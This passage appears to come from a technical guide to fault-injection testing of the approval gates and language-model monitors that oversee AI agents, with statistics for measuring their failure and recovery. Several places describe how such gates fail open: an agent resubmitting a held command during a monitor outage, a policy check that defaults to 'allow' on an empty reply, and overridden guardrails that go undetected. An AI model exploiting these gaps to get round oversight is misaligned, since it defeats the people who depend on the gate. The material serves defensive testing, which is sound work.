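Kraishan used a model to judge whether an agent had noticed a problem, then checked the model by grading 100 runs by hand. With three categories (no reaction, acknowledged, and noticed but explained away), agreement between Kraishan and the model was only 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A yes-or-no question raised it to 0.69, with the same answer in 85.9% of the 92 runs that both had graded. Someone testing an approval gate should likewise ask a grader only for distinctions that two graders can agree on. For example, they may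 agree on whether the logged reason is true, even if they wouldn't agree on how to rate its honesty on a five-point scale.

Even a fairly accurate grader can badly distort a low failure rate. Let *θ* be the true share of runs that contain a failure, *q*₁ the share of those that the grader catches, and *q*₀ the share of good runs that it correctly passes. The grader then reports a failure rate of

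*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.95, a true failure rate of 2% appears as 6.7% and a true rate of 4% appears as 8.4%, so when a gate's true failure rate doubles, its measured rate rises by only about a quarter.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the formula to recover the true rate:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

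The two error rates come from a sample of runs that people have graded as well as the grader. This sample has to be large when failures are rare. In the example, 100 hand-graded good runs would leave an uncertainty of about plus or minus 5 percentage points, which is too much to measure a rate of 2%. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,400 such runs. It takes less work for people to read every run that the grader flags, about 67 in 1,000, and to plant known failures among the runs to estimate how many the grader misses.

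The correction can also make a comparison worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had models grade other models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler scored each grader by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers but 0.09 on another's. When Fiedler used the same error rates to correct both models' results, the worse model came out ahead in one comparison, with high confidence. Something similar could happen with approval gates if failures are easy to spot in one gate's detailed logs but harder to spot in the other's brief ones. The tester therefore needs a hand-graded sample from each gate.

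It also helps to use different models as the grader and the monitor, since a model that misjudged a command once may well misjudge it again.

### Verdicts that vary without a fault

A language-model monitor can give different verdicts on identical evidence even when nothing is broken. Testers often try to prevent this by setting the model's temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness in its choice of words. This makes changed verdicts less common but doesn't eliminate them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another.

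In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had models read a record of an agent's actions along with a written policy and judge the actions safe or unsafe, a task very close to a monitor's. At temperature zero, two identical runs disagreed between 0.7% and 6.8% of the time, depending on the model. The rate for the most capable model, GPT-5.6-sol, was 6.3%.

GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts even when the policy's wording stayed the same. With the policy reworded but its meaning unchanged, the model changed 7% to 9%, depending on the kind of rewording. Without the baseline, this would look like a serious weakness, but subtracting it leaves an average of only 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

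Fault injection requires subtracting the fault-free rate from the rate under fault, separately for each failure class. If the gate allows 5% of unsafe actions without a fault and 8% with one, the fault accounts for about 3 percentage points, but the tester can't tell which individual approvals it caused. For faults that occur after the monitor, such as a shifted threshold or a dropped log entry, the tester can avoid this problem by recording the monitor's scores once and replaying them in every run.

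Malformed verdicts need separate treatment. With Gemini-3-Flash, Weng and colleagues found an excess of 7.6 points when they left out replies that their software couldn't read, and 26.6 points when they counted those replies as changed verdicts. For an approval gate, the failure class of an unreadable reply depends on whether the gate then holds the action, allows it or gets stuck.

Totals can stay steady even when individual verdicts change. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare chatbots' answers ten times. About 5% of its verdicts changed between runs, but no chatbot went from beating the reference model to losing to it, or the reverse. This is good enough for ranking chatbots. But in an approval gate, each verdict decides whether a particular command runs, so holding a safe action doesn't make up for letting an unsafe one through.

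### Loud and quiet faults

Kraishan's experiment with tool-using agents shows why noticing a fault and ending up in the right state need to be measured separately. Six models worked on 24 tasks in areas such as files, travel bookings and share trading. Three of the four faults were loud, meaning the tool returned an explicit error. The fourth was quiet, meaning the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

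| Fault | Runs analysed | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| None | 384 (306 for the third column) | 26.8% | 63.3% |

A tester who counts every alert after a fault as a detection will overrate the gate, because some of those alerts would have occurred anyway. Agents reported problems in 58.8% of runs with wrong values, but also in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked correctly. If false alarms are equally common when a value is wrong, the wrong value itself prompted a report in only about 44% of the runs that would otherwise have had none. The checks in Outcome Monitors even fired less often in runs with a silent fault (3.5%) than in runs without one (6.2%).

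The last column, where wrong values look almost harmless, covers only the final state of the agent's environment. An agent that reads a wrong fuel level and repeats it to the user still counts as having recovered. In an approval gate, the equivalent would be a false record.

Across all faults, agents recovered about as often when they noticed the problem (55.6% of runs) as when they didn't (55.7%). This comparison understates the link between noticing and recovery, because wrong values were the hardest faults to notice but among the easiest to recover from. Within each type of fault, agents that noticed did recover more often, but the link became too weak to be sure of once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points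 more often, with no clear difference in recovery.

The contrast between loud and quiet faults probably applies to monitors too, but the percentages may not. Kraishan told the agents to keep working towards their goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, whereas monitors are told to look for trouble. Telling a monitor to check its evidence may not help it notice wrong values, since two of the models noticed no more of them when Kraishan told them to check each tool result. The recovery results carry over least, because these agents could often call a tool again, whereas an approval gate can't undo a deletion it has let through.

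### Finding the fault from the records

When a system fails in service, there is no injector's log, so staff have to work out what happened from the system's ordinary records. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of diagnosis by giving language models 250 records of faulty runs and 25 of normal ones, from five agent applications, and asking the models to rank the most likely explanations from among the ten faults and "no fault".

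Every model diagnosed explicit errors well, ranking the right fault among its top three in at least 23 of 25 cases when a tool had failed outright. For the overridden guardrail, no model did this in more than one of 25 cases, and the usual answer was "no fault". The models also had difficulty locating the faults, and the best model's first choice of component was right 31% of the time. Its individual answers were also unstable. A repeat run at temperature zero changed 48% of its first choices, although its overall accuracy moved by less than a point.

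Seeing a normal run of the same task alongside the faulty one helped with some faults. For one model, it added 55 percentage points to the share of oversized responses identified. It didn't help with the overridden guardrail. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the intact guardrail also passing harmless inputs, which makes the two records look the same. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own quality check, which required a request that broke the policy. If the intact guardrail would have approved the request anyway, the override changed nothing, and the run belongs under "masked".

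This result is more relevant to oversight than Kraishan's, because a guardrail is a safety mechanism. Overridden guardrails may still be possible to find, since the models had no special training for the job and Zhang and colleagues didn't try a simple program that reapplies the policy to every approved request. For an approval gate, the tester can make the override visible by choosing proposals that the intact gate reliably holds. Staff investigating a real incident can't choose the proposals, so they need the log to keep the full evidence behind each verdict to rerun the check on a working copy of the gate.

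## Measuring availability and recovery time

Failure classes record what went wrong in a run, but not how long it lasted. For an approval gate, the tester has to measure both service availability and protection availability. Service availability is the share of time in which proposed actions still get a decision and legitimate ones can proceed. Protection availability is the share of time in which the gate would stop an unsafe action.

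Suppose the monitor is down for 100 of the 1,000 steps in a run and the gate is otherwise perfect. If the gate fails open, legitimate actions always go ahead, so service availability is 100%. But the gate would stop an unsafe action at only 900 steps, so protection availability is 90%. If the gate fails closed, service availability is 90% and protection availability is 100%.

Combining the two figures hides this difference, because both gates have an average of 95% and a harmonic mean of 94.7%. Both formulas treat the two figures alike. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses the harmonic mean to score its proposed gate, which checks the actions of robots controlled by language models. The score combines the share of attacks that fail with the share of legitimate tasks that succeed. It is more careful than an average because a gate that blocks everything scores zero.

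Testers can measure service availability from ordinary proposals. Protection availability also counts the steps at which nobody proposed anything unsafe, so to measure it, testers have to submit known unsafe proposals throughout the run. They also need a second block behind the gate in case one gets through.

Multiplying protection availability by the monitor's catch rate gives the share of unsafe actions that the gate stops only if unsafe actions are equally likely at every step, and they may not be. An agent that resubmits a held command every 50 steps will get it through a fail-open gate during a 100-step outage, even if the agent cannot tell that the monitor is down.

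### Choosing between fail-open and fail-closed

Failing closed makes sense when a mistake is hard to undo and waiting does little harm, as with deleting backups. It also removes any reason to crash the monitor to get a command through. ATLAS, one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, has a separate safety system that can override its ordinary controls and put the equipment into a safe state. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) argues that such protection also lets physicists push the machine further, because safety depends less on every part working correctly.

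AI developers also sometimes accept downtime in exchange for protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training while the company built a classifier to monitor it. Most of the paused training had resumed by publication, but some was to stay paused until someone had reviewed it by hand.

The argument for failing open is that holding an action can also do harm, for example if the monitor crashes while an agent is halfway through restoring a failed server. A gate that fails closed also gives attackers a way to stop all work, and Chepuri and Srivastava's attacks include false warnings that keep a robot standing still. Staff who lose a day to a broken monitor may switch the gate off and forget to switch it back on. If the agent only sorts email into folders, and someone can reverse its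 mistakes from the log, failing open is probably the better choice.

A gate can also treat actions differently during an outage, for example by letting through commands that only read data and holding everything else. If each step brings one legitimate action and 80% of these only read data, 980 of the 1,000 still go ahead. Protection is complete only if reading is harmless, and reading a file of passwords can do harm.

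AuthGuard-R makes a similar distinction for robots. It checks each action against a mission that the operator has signed. For ordinary actions it fails closed, refusing the action if the mission has expired, a field is missing or the checking program has an error. Chepuri and Srivastava propose a separate, small set of emergency actions that the operator approves in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. Each would be allowed only under narrow conditions. If the checking program crashes, the robot must not carry out the language model's proposed action unchecked.

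Their experiments didn't test the emergency set. The gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that two language models produced, but it was working normally throughout. An early mistake shows why the conditions matter. The gate let a robot return to base because the policy didn't say that the battery had to be low. Returning to base belongs on an emergency list, but without that condition it became a way to abandon a mission. The emergency actions also need a component that still works when the gate doesn't, so a tester should crash the gate and then request each action. For the agent that looks after servers, the list might include pausing the agent and calling the engineer on duty.

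### Failing open by accident

Some gates fail open unintentionally. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. One of them, the programming agent Gemini CLI, has an optional policy check that asks a model whether to allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user. The check returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Of the six ways the check can end, five allow the call. Two later guards would fail closed if the check reported an error, but they never act because the check returns an ordinary approval instead.

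The same study found 146 gaps in which a program accepted an invalid reply or replaced it with a default, in 30 of the 40 systems. Not all of them concern safety, and the researchers judged only 23 technically exploitable. Still, a designer's statement that a gate fails closed is weak evidence that it does. The tester should inject an empty reply, an unreadable reply, a refused connection and a timeout separately, since the code may handle each differently.

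### Availability over the long run

When a system alternates between working and being down, its availability settles over time at

mean up time / (mean up time + mean down time).

A gate that works for 990 steps on average and is then down for 10 is available 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that the system is always either up or down, that every outage ends, and that later cycles are on average like earlier ones. A gate that degrades with each restart breaks the last assumption. Service and protection need separate calculations, because a fail-open gate may lose protection many times without ever losing service.

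In fault injection, the tester largely determines the up time by choosing how often to inject faults. A gate that takes 10 steps to recover is up 80% of the time with a fault every 50 steps, but 99.9% of the time with a fault every 10,000 steps. The tests therefore measure the down time, and the up time has to be calculated from the rate of faults in the field.

Downtime also depends on whether the gate fails open or closed, because people notice some outages much sooner than others. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) studied 150 incident reports from systems that combine several AI components and found that crashes took 12 minutes to detect on average, while silent failures took 4.2 days. Suppose a monitor works for 30 days on average before it fails, and repairing it takes 30 minutes once someone knows. If staff notice a fail-closed gate as quickly as a crash, its service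 availability is 99.9%. If they notice a fail-open gate as slowly as a silent failure, its protection availability is 87.7%. The earlier example, in which both gates were down for 100 steps, therefore understated the fail-open gate's relative downtime. A fail-open gate that reliably raises an alert could avoid most of this extra downtime.

High average availability can still include a very long outage, but only over a much longer period. After eleven months without protection, as in the Anthropic outage that The Next Web described, a gate would have to work for about 916 years to bring its protection availability up to 99.9%.

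### The stages of an outage

A system can lose both protection and service in a single outage. In this invented example, the approval gate's evidence feed starts truncating the agent's history, as in the deleted-backups case.

| Step | Stage | Event | Protection | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Onset | The feed starts to cut the history short | Down | Up |
| 130 | Detection | A reviewer notices a wrong approval | Down | Up |
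| 135 | Containment | Staff set the gate to hold everything | Up | Down |
| 180 | Repair | Staff correct the setting | Up | Down |
| 200 | Verified return | The gate judges known cases correctly and reopens | Up | Up |

The detection time is 30 steps and the recovery time is 100, both counted from the onset. Protection is down for 35 steps and service for 65, so over a run of 1,000 steps, protection availability is 96.5% and service availability is 93.5%. Reporting only the recovery time would suggest that protection was down for 100 steps. Faster containment would improve protection availability but reduce service availability, while a faster repair would improve only service availability.

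The injector's log gives the fault's onset if its clock agrees with the gate's. The tool that Seyedghorban and colleagues built avoids clock mismatches by writing each fault's type, and any delay it adds, into the same record as the operation it affects. Detection is harder to define. The tester should record it as the time when an alert reaches a person, or a program that acts on it, not when a warning enters a log that nobody reads.

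*When Errors Become Narratives*, the study of 22 incidents in one agent system, shows how warnings can fail to reach people. In one incident, the message gateway was down for nine hours. A quiet-hours filter suppressed the alerts, and another check only wrote a warning to the log. In another, a monitoring script stopped running for seven days because nothing was checking it. Alerts about a component therefore need a route that doesn't pass through that component.

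*When Errors Become Narratives* reports incidents in which failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days and took ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair. The study included only incidents with a silent phase, so this ratio wouldn't apply to crashes. People found about 70% of the failures by looking at the system's output. This kind of detection helps less with approval gates, because few people look at the actions a gate approves.

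### Measuring faster recovery

Paul and Nandy also tested whether added protections shorten recovery. They built a system with six parts, including a document search, a language model and a set of tools, and wrote 23 fault scenarios. One scenario silently replaced the model behind the document search, and another gradually slowed a tool. They ran each scenario 100 times with each protection and 100 times without it. The protections included circuit breakers, which stop calls to a part that keeps failing, and quality gates, which check what one part passes to the next.

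Systems with three or more protections recovered in 8.4 minutes on average (plus or minus 2.1), compared with 28.7 minutes (plus or minus 5.3) for systems with only basic monitoring. This is a 71% reduction, but Paul and Nandy call the comparison naive because production teams usually have automatic retries in addition to monitoring. They report mean times but not the share of trials that recovered or the time limit, so it's unclear how any trials that never recovered affected the result.

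For silent failures, faster repair may hardly matter. If detection takes 4.2 days, saving 20 minutes on the repair shortens the outage by about 0.3%. The quality gates caught 73% of the silent failures before they reached users, which probably helps users far more than a repair 20 minutes faster.

### Checking that the gate has recovered

A component can start responding again without having recovered. During the nine-hour gateway outage, a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. In another incident in the same system, a component couldn't find one of its files and ran in an unfiltered mode for five days while its tests passed. A restarted monitor could similarly have an old threshold or lack the agent's history and still respond to every watchdog check.

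The tester can settle this with cases whose correct outcome is known. These should include safe proposals as well as unsafe ones, because a gate that holds everything gets every unsafe case right. The cases must also enter through the evidence feed. In the example above, a tester who gave the full history directly to the monitor would get a correct score while the feed was still truncating that history. Liao's markers tested repairs in the same way. For each case, the tester checks the verdict, the action and the log entry.

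A recovery test works better with cases that the healthy gate always judges correctly. If a healthy gate got each case right only 95% of the time, it would fail a test that required 20 correct verdicts in a row about 64% of the time. With reliable cases, even a short test can detect serious damage. A monitor that still misses half of the unsafe cases would get five of them right in a row only about 3% of the time. A monitor with subtler damage could easily pass, so some cases should resemble the ones that the fault affected.

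The known cases also need to be tested, by running them while the fault is still active and confirming that the gate fails them. In the agent system described in *When Errors Become Narratives*, 67 checks had passed for months although each ran an empty piece of code. The operator discovered this only by deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to catch and seeing that check pass.

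If the tester submits a test case every 10 steps, the measured recovery time is uncertain by up to 10 steps. A gate may recover briefly and fail again, so the tester should require several correct verdicts in a row and date the recovery from the first of them.

### Retrying without noticing the fault

A correct result after a fault doesn't prove that the system detected the fault. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two language models 31 mathematics problems and a set of tools. In the corrupted runs, they replaced the result of one tool call with a plausible wrong one. Without a checking step, one model answered 72.4% of the problems correctly and the other 81.5%. When they always asked the agent to check its work before finishing, both models answered every graded problem correctly, across 55 corrupted runs in total.

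In 39 of those runs, the agent made a different tool call after the corrupted one. In 11 it repeated the same call, and in 5 it made no further call. Because the fault affected only one call, all 11 repeats returned the correct value. An agent that repeated every call regardless of the result would also have received it, and the experimenters acknowledge that retrying may explain part of the recovery. But an agent can also detect an error before retrying. One agent asked a tool for the value of 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3 and got 88/5. It worked out that the answer should be 16, flagged the result as wrong and then repeated the call.

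The experimenters also had agents restart the whole problem once they explicitly detected the corruption, and all 81 graded attempts succeeded. This is encouraging for short tasks with a one-off fault near the start, but it doesn't show that restarting would help if the tool stayed broken.

To tell the two apart, a tester can keep the fault active for the repeated call. An agent that only retries will get the same wrong value again and probably accept it, but one that has worked out the right answer should still reject it. If the approval gate requests a second score and gets a correct one, the tester should also record a recovery but leave the detection time blank, unless there is evidence that the gate had found a problem with the first score.

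### Runs that never recover

Some runs will still be down when the tester stops them. Suppose that 80 of 100 runs recover, in 10 steps on average, and 20 are still down at a limit of 200 steps. The mean over the recovered runs is 10 steps. If the tester counts the other runs as 200 steps each, the mean is

(80 × 10 + 20 × 200)/100 = 48 steps.

Neither figure is the true mean recovery time. The first leaves out the worst runs, and the second is a lower bound, since the 20 runs might have recovered at step 201 or never. The second also depends on the limit. If the limit were 1,000 steps and the same 20 runs were still down when it was reached, the capped mean would be 208.

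The mean over recovered runs can get worse when the gate improves. If a new version also recovers in 15 of the 20 failed runs, taking 100 steps on average, this mean rises from 10 to about 24 steps because it now includes the slow recoveries. The capped mean falls from 48 to 33. A team that tracked only the mean over recovered runs might reject the better version.

It is better to report the share of runs that recovered, the limit, and the distribution of recovery times. In the first version, 80% recovered within 200 steps. The tester can also give the step by which half of all 100 runs had recovered, which doesn't change if the limit is extended. The step by which 90% had recovered is unknown, so the report should give it as "more than 200". A chart of the share of runs still down at each step shows all of this. The limit should be long enough to include slow recoveries, and ideally as long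 as the gate might run in service before a person steps in.

Unrecovered runs also violate the long-run formula's assumption that every outage ends. If one fault in five leaves the gate down for good, the chance that it is still working after ten faults is about 11%, and without outside repair its availability eventually drops to zero. In service, someone would presumably repair it. If that takes 1,000 steps, the mean down time is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 208 steps. With a mean up time of 10,000 steps, the gate is available 98% of the time. Using only the runs that recovered by themselves would give 99.9% and understate the down time about twentyfold.

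Incident records leave out ongoing outages in the same way. *When Errors Become Narratives* covers only incidents with a completed review, so its 60-day maximum is the longest silence that anyone had found and investigated. The 4.2-day average in Paul and Nandy's reports also excludes failures that nobody had noticed yet.

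## Planning the runs and analysing the results

A sweep of the approval gate might cover five locations (the evidence feed, the monitor, the decision rule, the enforcement gate, and the log with its watchdog), four corruption rates (1%, 5%, 20% and 50%) and four schedules (random, periodic, bursts and state-triggered). Trying every combination gives 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 cells, or 8,000 runs at 100 runs per cell. One-off faults need a separate test because they have no rate. The sweep also needs fault-free runs, but all 80 cells can share one set.

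Each run is one task, and it fails if the gate lets through any unsafe proposal. If the runs are independent and a share *p* of *n* runs fail, the 95% interval for the true failure rate extends about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

to either side. With 50 failures in 100 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Narrowing that to 5 points either way takes about 385 runs per cell, or 30,800 in total. At two minutes per run on one machine, the smaller sweep takes 11 days and the larger one 43.

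A tester who doesn't know the rate to be measured can plan for a rate of 50%. That rate needs the most runs, so the interval will be at least as narrow as planned. This answers the objection by Guo, He and Li (2017), in *Application-Level Resilience Modeling for HPC Fault Tolerance*, that calculating the number of runs requires an estimate of the rate being measured.

*ZOFI* (Porpodas, 2019) notes that studies of bit flips in programs usually pick the number of injections arbitrarily, from a few hundred to a few thousand. Porpodas ran campaigns of 50 to 6,400 injections, repeating each size ten times. The average of the ten 50-injection campaigns was quite accurate, but single campaigns of that size varied too much to trust.

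### A coarse screen first

Most of the 80 cells don't need 385 runs. If the gate almost never fails at 1% and almost always fails at 50%, the rates in between are more informative. A screen with 20 runs per cell takes 1,600 runs. If it shows failures rising sharply around 12 cells, 385 new runs for each of them add 4,620. The total of 6,220 is about a fifth of what 385 runs in all 80 cells would take. Some of the 12 should be new cells at intermediate rates, such as 10% if the monitor rarely fails at 5% and usually fails at 20%.

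Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023), in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, similarly propose searching for the boundaries of safe behaviour first and then injecting faults near them. This is a research proposal. In early experiments, they tried to learn a model of a simulated road with two vehicles, but the models became so complicated that the learning often failed to finish.

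A coarse screen can miss rare failures. A cell with a true failure rate of 5% produces no failures in 20 runs about 36% of the time. The tester should therefore sample densely in cells where a failure would be especially serious, such as a misplaced exemption at the enforcement gate, whatever the screen finds. The final estimate for each cell should use only runs made after the screen, because the tester chose the cells partly for screening results that may have been due to chance.

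### Changing one factor at a time

A cheaper plan starts from one baseline cell and changes the location, the rate or the schedule, but never two of them together. This needs only 11 cells (1 + 4 + 3 + 3). It works if each factor has the same effect whatever the others are, but that often isn't true. Say the gate asks the monitor for a score up to three times and then lets the action through, while the evidence feed simply waits for a late record. The failure rates might be:

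| | Random faults | Bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence feed | 2% | 2% |
| Monitor | 2% | 60% |

If the baseline is random faults at the evidence feed, the plan covers every cell in this table except the one with 60%. The tester would conclude that neither the location nor the schedule matters, and would miss the effect of changing both together, which statisticians call an interaction.

As a compromise, 20 well-chosen cells can include every pair of settings at least once. At 80 runs each, they take 1,600 runs, the same as the coarse screen. They would test bursts at the monitor at only one of the four rates, so they could still miss a failure that also needs a high rate.

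Which of two designs is better can also depend on the number of faults. *A tool assisted methodology to harden programs against multi-faults injections* (2023) describes how one program can be more robust than another against up to *n* faults, yet more attacks succeed against it at *n* + 1. A tester choosing between two gates should therefore compare them at several fault rates.

### Controls and matched runs

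The sweep needs fault-free runs both with no injector and with an idle one. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* used 450 of each and compared every faulted run with an idle-injector run of the same task and seed. None of its 18 tests for side effects of the injector was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction also makes a real side effect easier to miss, so this is weaker evidence of no side effects than it may seem. The size of the difference, with its uncertainty interval, is more informative.

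Testing two designs on the same cases makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the current gate fails on 60 of 400 cases and a new version fails on 40. Both fail on 35, only the current gate fails on 25, and only the new version fails on 5. The difference is 5 percentage points, with an interval of about 2.4 to 7.6. If each gate had been tested on its own 400 cases, the interval would be 0.4 to 9.6, and matching the precision of the paired test would take three times as many runs. Pairing helps because cases that are hard for both gates no longer add to the uncertainty.

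Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee an identical run, because the injector in that study repeats its choices only if the agent makes the same tool calls, and the agent may make different ones. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, avoided this variation by saving and replaying 96 language model responses, so that no model ran during the tests. The system under test resembles an approval gate. It checks whether an agent has authority for an action, sends the action to a target such as a ticket database, and records the result. Xu used the target's own record as the oracle.

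Xu compared four versions of the system. When the authorisation was invalid, the fail-open version carried out 100 of 100 actions and the three stricter versions carried out none. The simplest fail-closed version was as fast as the fail-open one. The full version, which also kept durable records and checked with the target after a crash, ran at about a seventh of the speed. When Xu prevented the full version from saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

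Replays can also save time. To inject a fault at step 900, a tester normally has to repeat 899 fault-free steps, but starting from a saved state at step 800 reduces that to about 100. Dietrich, Thomas and Mnich (2023), in *Checkpoint Placement for Systematic Fault-Injection Campaigns*, calculated where to save such states in tests of small programs. They placed 16 saved states according to when the faults occur, instead of spacing them evenly, and cut the repeated work by 88% to 99.9%. For an approval gate, runs that start from the same saved state share a history, so the tester should count them as repeats of one case. The tester still needs to check that the fault took effect in each replay, as Tian and colleagues did with their robot arms.

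### Rules to fix beforehand

Before the first run, the tester should write down the failure classes, the comparisons to make, how to treat runs in which no fault fired or the gate never recovered, and when to stop testing.

Because results fluctuate, stopping as soon as a difference looks significant makes a false finding more likely. If a tester compares two equally good gates, checks after every 100 runs and stops once the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of finding a false difference within 1,000 runs is about 19%. Fixing the number of runs in advance and testing only once, at the end, keeps that chance at 5%. A tester can still stop early by using a stricter threshold designed for repeated checks.

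Xu stored the main analysis plan several hours before the first Windows run. In 500 runs on each platform, Xu couldn't tell from the records whether the target's reply had really been lost or delayed. Xu classed those runs as unknown and wrote a second plan for new runs with better records. The new runs started seven minutes later. Because Xu had already seen the first results, the paper reports the second set separately.

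The tester also has to decide which runs could support a given claim. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave false data to agents that handle shop orders and flight bookings. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false data and also saw evidence against it at some point. In 27 of these, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the affected information, so only the other 17 could show an agent ignoring evidence it already had. Similarly, a test of an approval gate can show that a monitor ignored a withdrawn permission only if the monitor received the withdrawal before it gave its score.

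He and colleagues included a case only if normal use of the tools could reveal the evidence in time. That criterion doesn't depend on what the agent did, but the split between 17 and 27 does, so the split can't be used to measure the effect of early evidence.

### Intervals and the rule of three

The simple formula for a 95% confidence interval is unreliable when failures are rare. With 2 failures in 100 runs, it gives a range from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.6% to 7.0%.

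Chance can strongly affect the results when each configuration is tested only a few times. *AgentCheck* ran ten tests for each fault and agent. The Wilson interval for a score of ten extends down to 72%, and the interval for a score of eight runs from 49% to 94%, so a difference between 10 and 8 means little. Gupta ran only two trials per configuration, so the totals are usable but the results for individual configurations are not.

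A comparison needs an interval for the difference. In the MCP-Injector study, agents using the smaller of two models completed 95.6% of their faulted runs, and those using the larger completed 91.1%. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 9.3 percentage points. The smaller model may well be better at finishing under faults, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

When no run fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. No failures in 300 runs still allows a rate near 1%. At that rate, if a fault lasts for a month in which agents make 100 unsafe proposals, about one could lead to an unsafe action. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, almost as many as the full dense sweep.

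Confidence intervals account only for random variation in which runs the tester sampled. Guo and colleagues flipped random bits in scientific programs and counted how often the program still gave an acceptable result. For one program, the share was 62% with 1,000 injections and 78% with 6,000. Two other programs scored 81% and 86% with 1,000 injections, but their order reversed with 3,000, when they scored 91% and 81%. Guo and colleagues attribute these differences to the randomness of the method, but the margin of error with 1,000 independent injections is only about 3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap. Something else probably differed between the campaigns. Repeating a few cells on another day would help a tester notice this kind of problem.

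### Many runs, few cases

The 100 runs in a cell might be ten tasks repeated ten times. If some tasks always fail and others never do, the repeats add almost nothing. Statisticians describe this with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. With *m* runs per task, *n* runs are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

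independent ones. With ten runs per task and *ρ* = 0.5, 100 runs are worth about 18, and the margin at a 50% failure rate grows from 10 points to 23. It's usually better to run 100 different tasks once each, with a few repeats to see how much the verdicts vary.

Xu's study has 7,513 runs on each platform but only 24 cases. In the follow-up test, where the target's reply was late or lost, the three simpler versions carried out the same action more than once in 66 of 100 runs, while the full version never did. The 66% mostly reflects which actions were tested. Adding an alert and updating a ticket always happened twice, so a test with only alerts would have given 100%. Moving a case to a new state never happened twice, because the target checked the old state first.

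The runs came from 12 cases, so they weren't all independent. If they had been, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10¹⁹ tests. With each case counted once, eight favoured the full version and four were ties, which gives a probability of 0.008, or about 0.10 after adjusting for 13 comparisons. Xu presents this calculation only as an illustration. It casts little doubt on the protection, which works for a well-understood reason, but the evidence for other kinds of action is much weaker than the number of runs suggests. The matching counts on Windows and Linux add little evidence, since both platforms replayed the same responses.

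The same problem affects the rule of three. Xu's full version wrongly blocked none of 1,000 legitimate actions, which would put the 95% upper limit on the rate of wrongful blocks at 0.3%. However, those runs used only eight distinct proposals. If each proposal always gets the same result, the limit is about 31%.

A tester can allow for repeated tasks with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tasks at random, with all their runs, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of these results gives the interval. The method needs a reasonable number of different tasks. In some of Xu's comparisons, every proposal gave the same result, so the interval had zero width, even though the estimate wasn't necessarily exact.

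### Eighty comparisons at once

Even if the faults make no difference anywhere, comparing all 80 cells with the fault-free runs at the 5% level will produce about four false alarms on average. These may occur together because every cell is compared with the same fault-free runs. If those runs happen to have unusually few failures, every cell will look worse by comparison. A common rule of thumb is to make the shared set larger than a cell by a factor of the square root of the number of cells, which here means about 900 runs.

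The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each cell would need a probability of about 0.06% or less. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest probability with 5%/80, the next with 5%/79 and so on, and stops at the first that isn't small enough. Xu planned 44 comparisons in six groups and applied Holm's method within each group.

Both corrections make it easier to miss a real weakness, which may be the worse mistake with a safety mechanism. In the screening stage, following up every uncorrected alarm with new runs makes more sense. If 70 of the 80 cells are harmless, on average about 3.5 will give a false alarm in the first round and about 0.2 in both rounds.

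### When a lower percentage means more failures

If a gate has 1,000 places where a fault could occur and 100 of them are critical, a random fault causes a failure 10% of the time. If a new version adds 1,000 places where a fault does no harm, the figure drops to 5%, even though all 100 critical places are still there.

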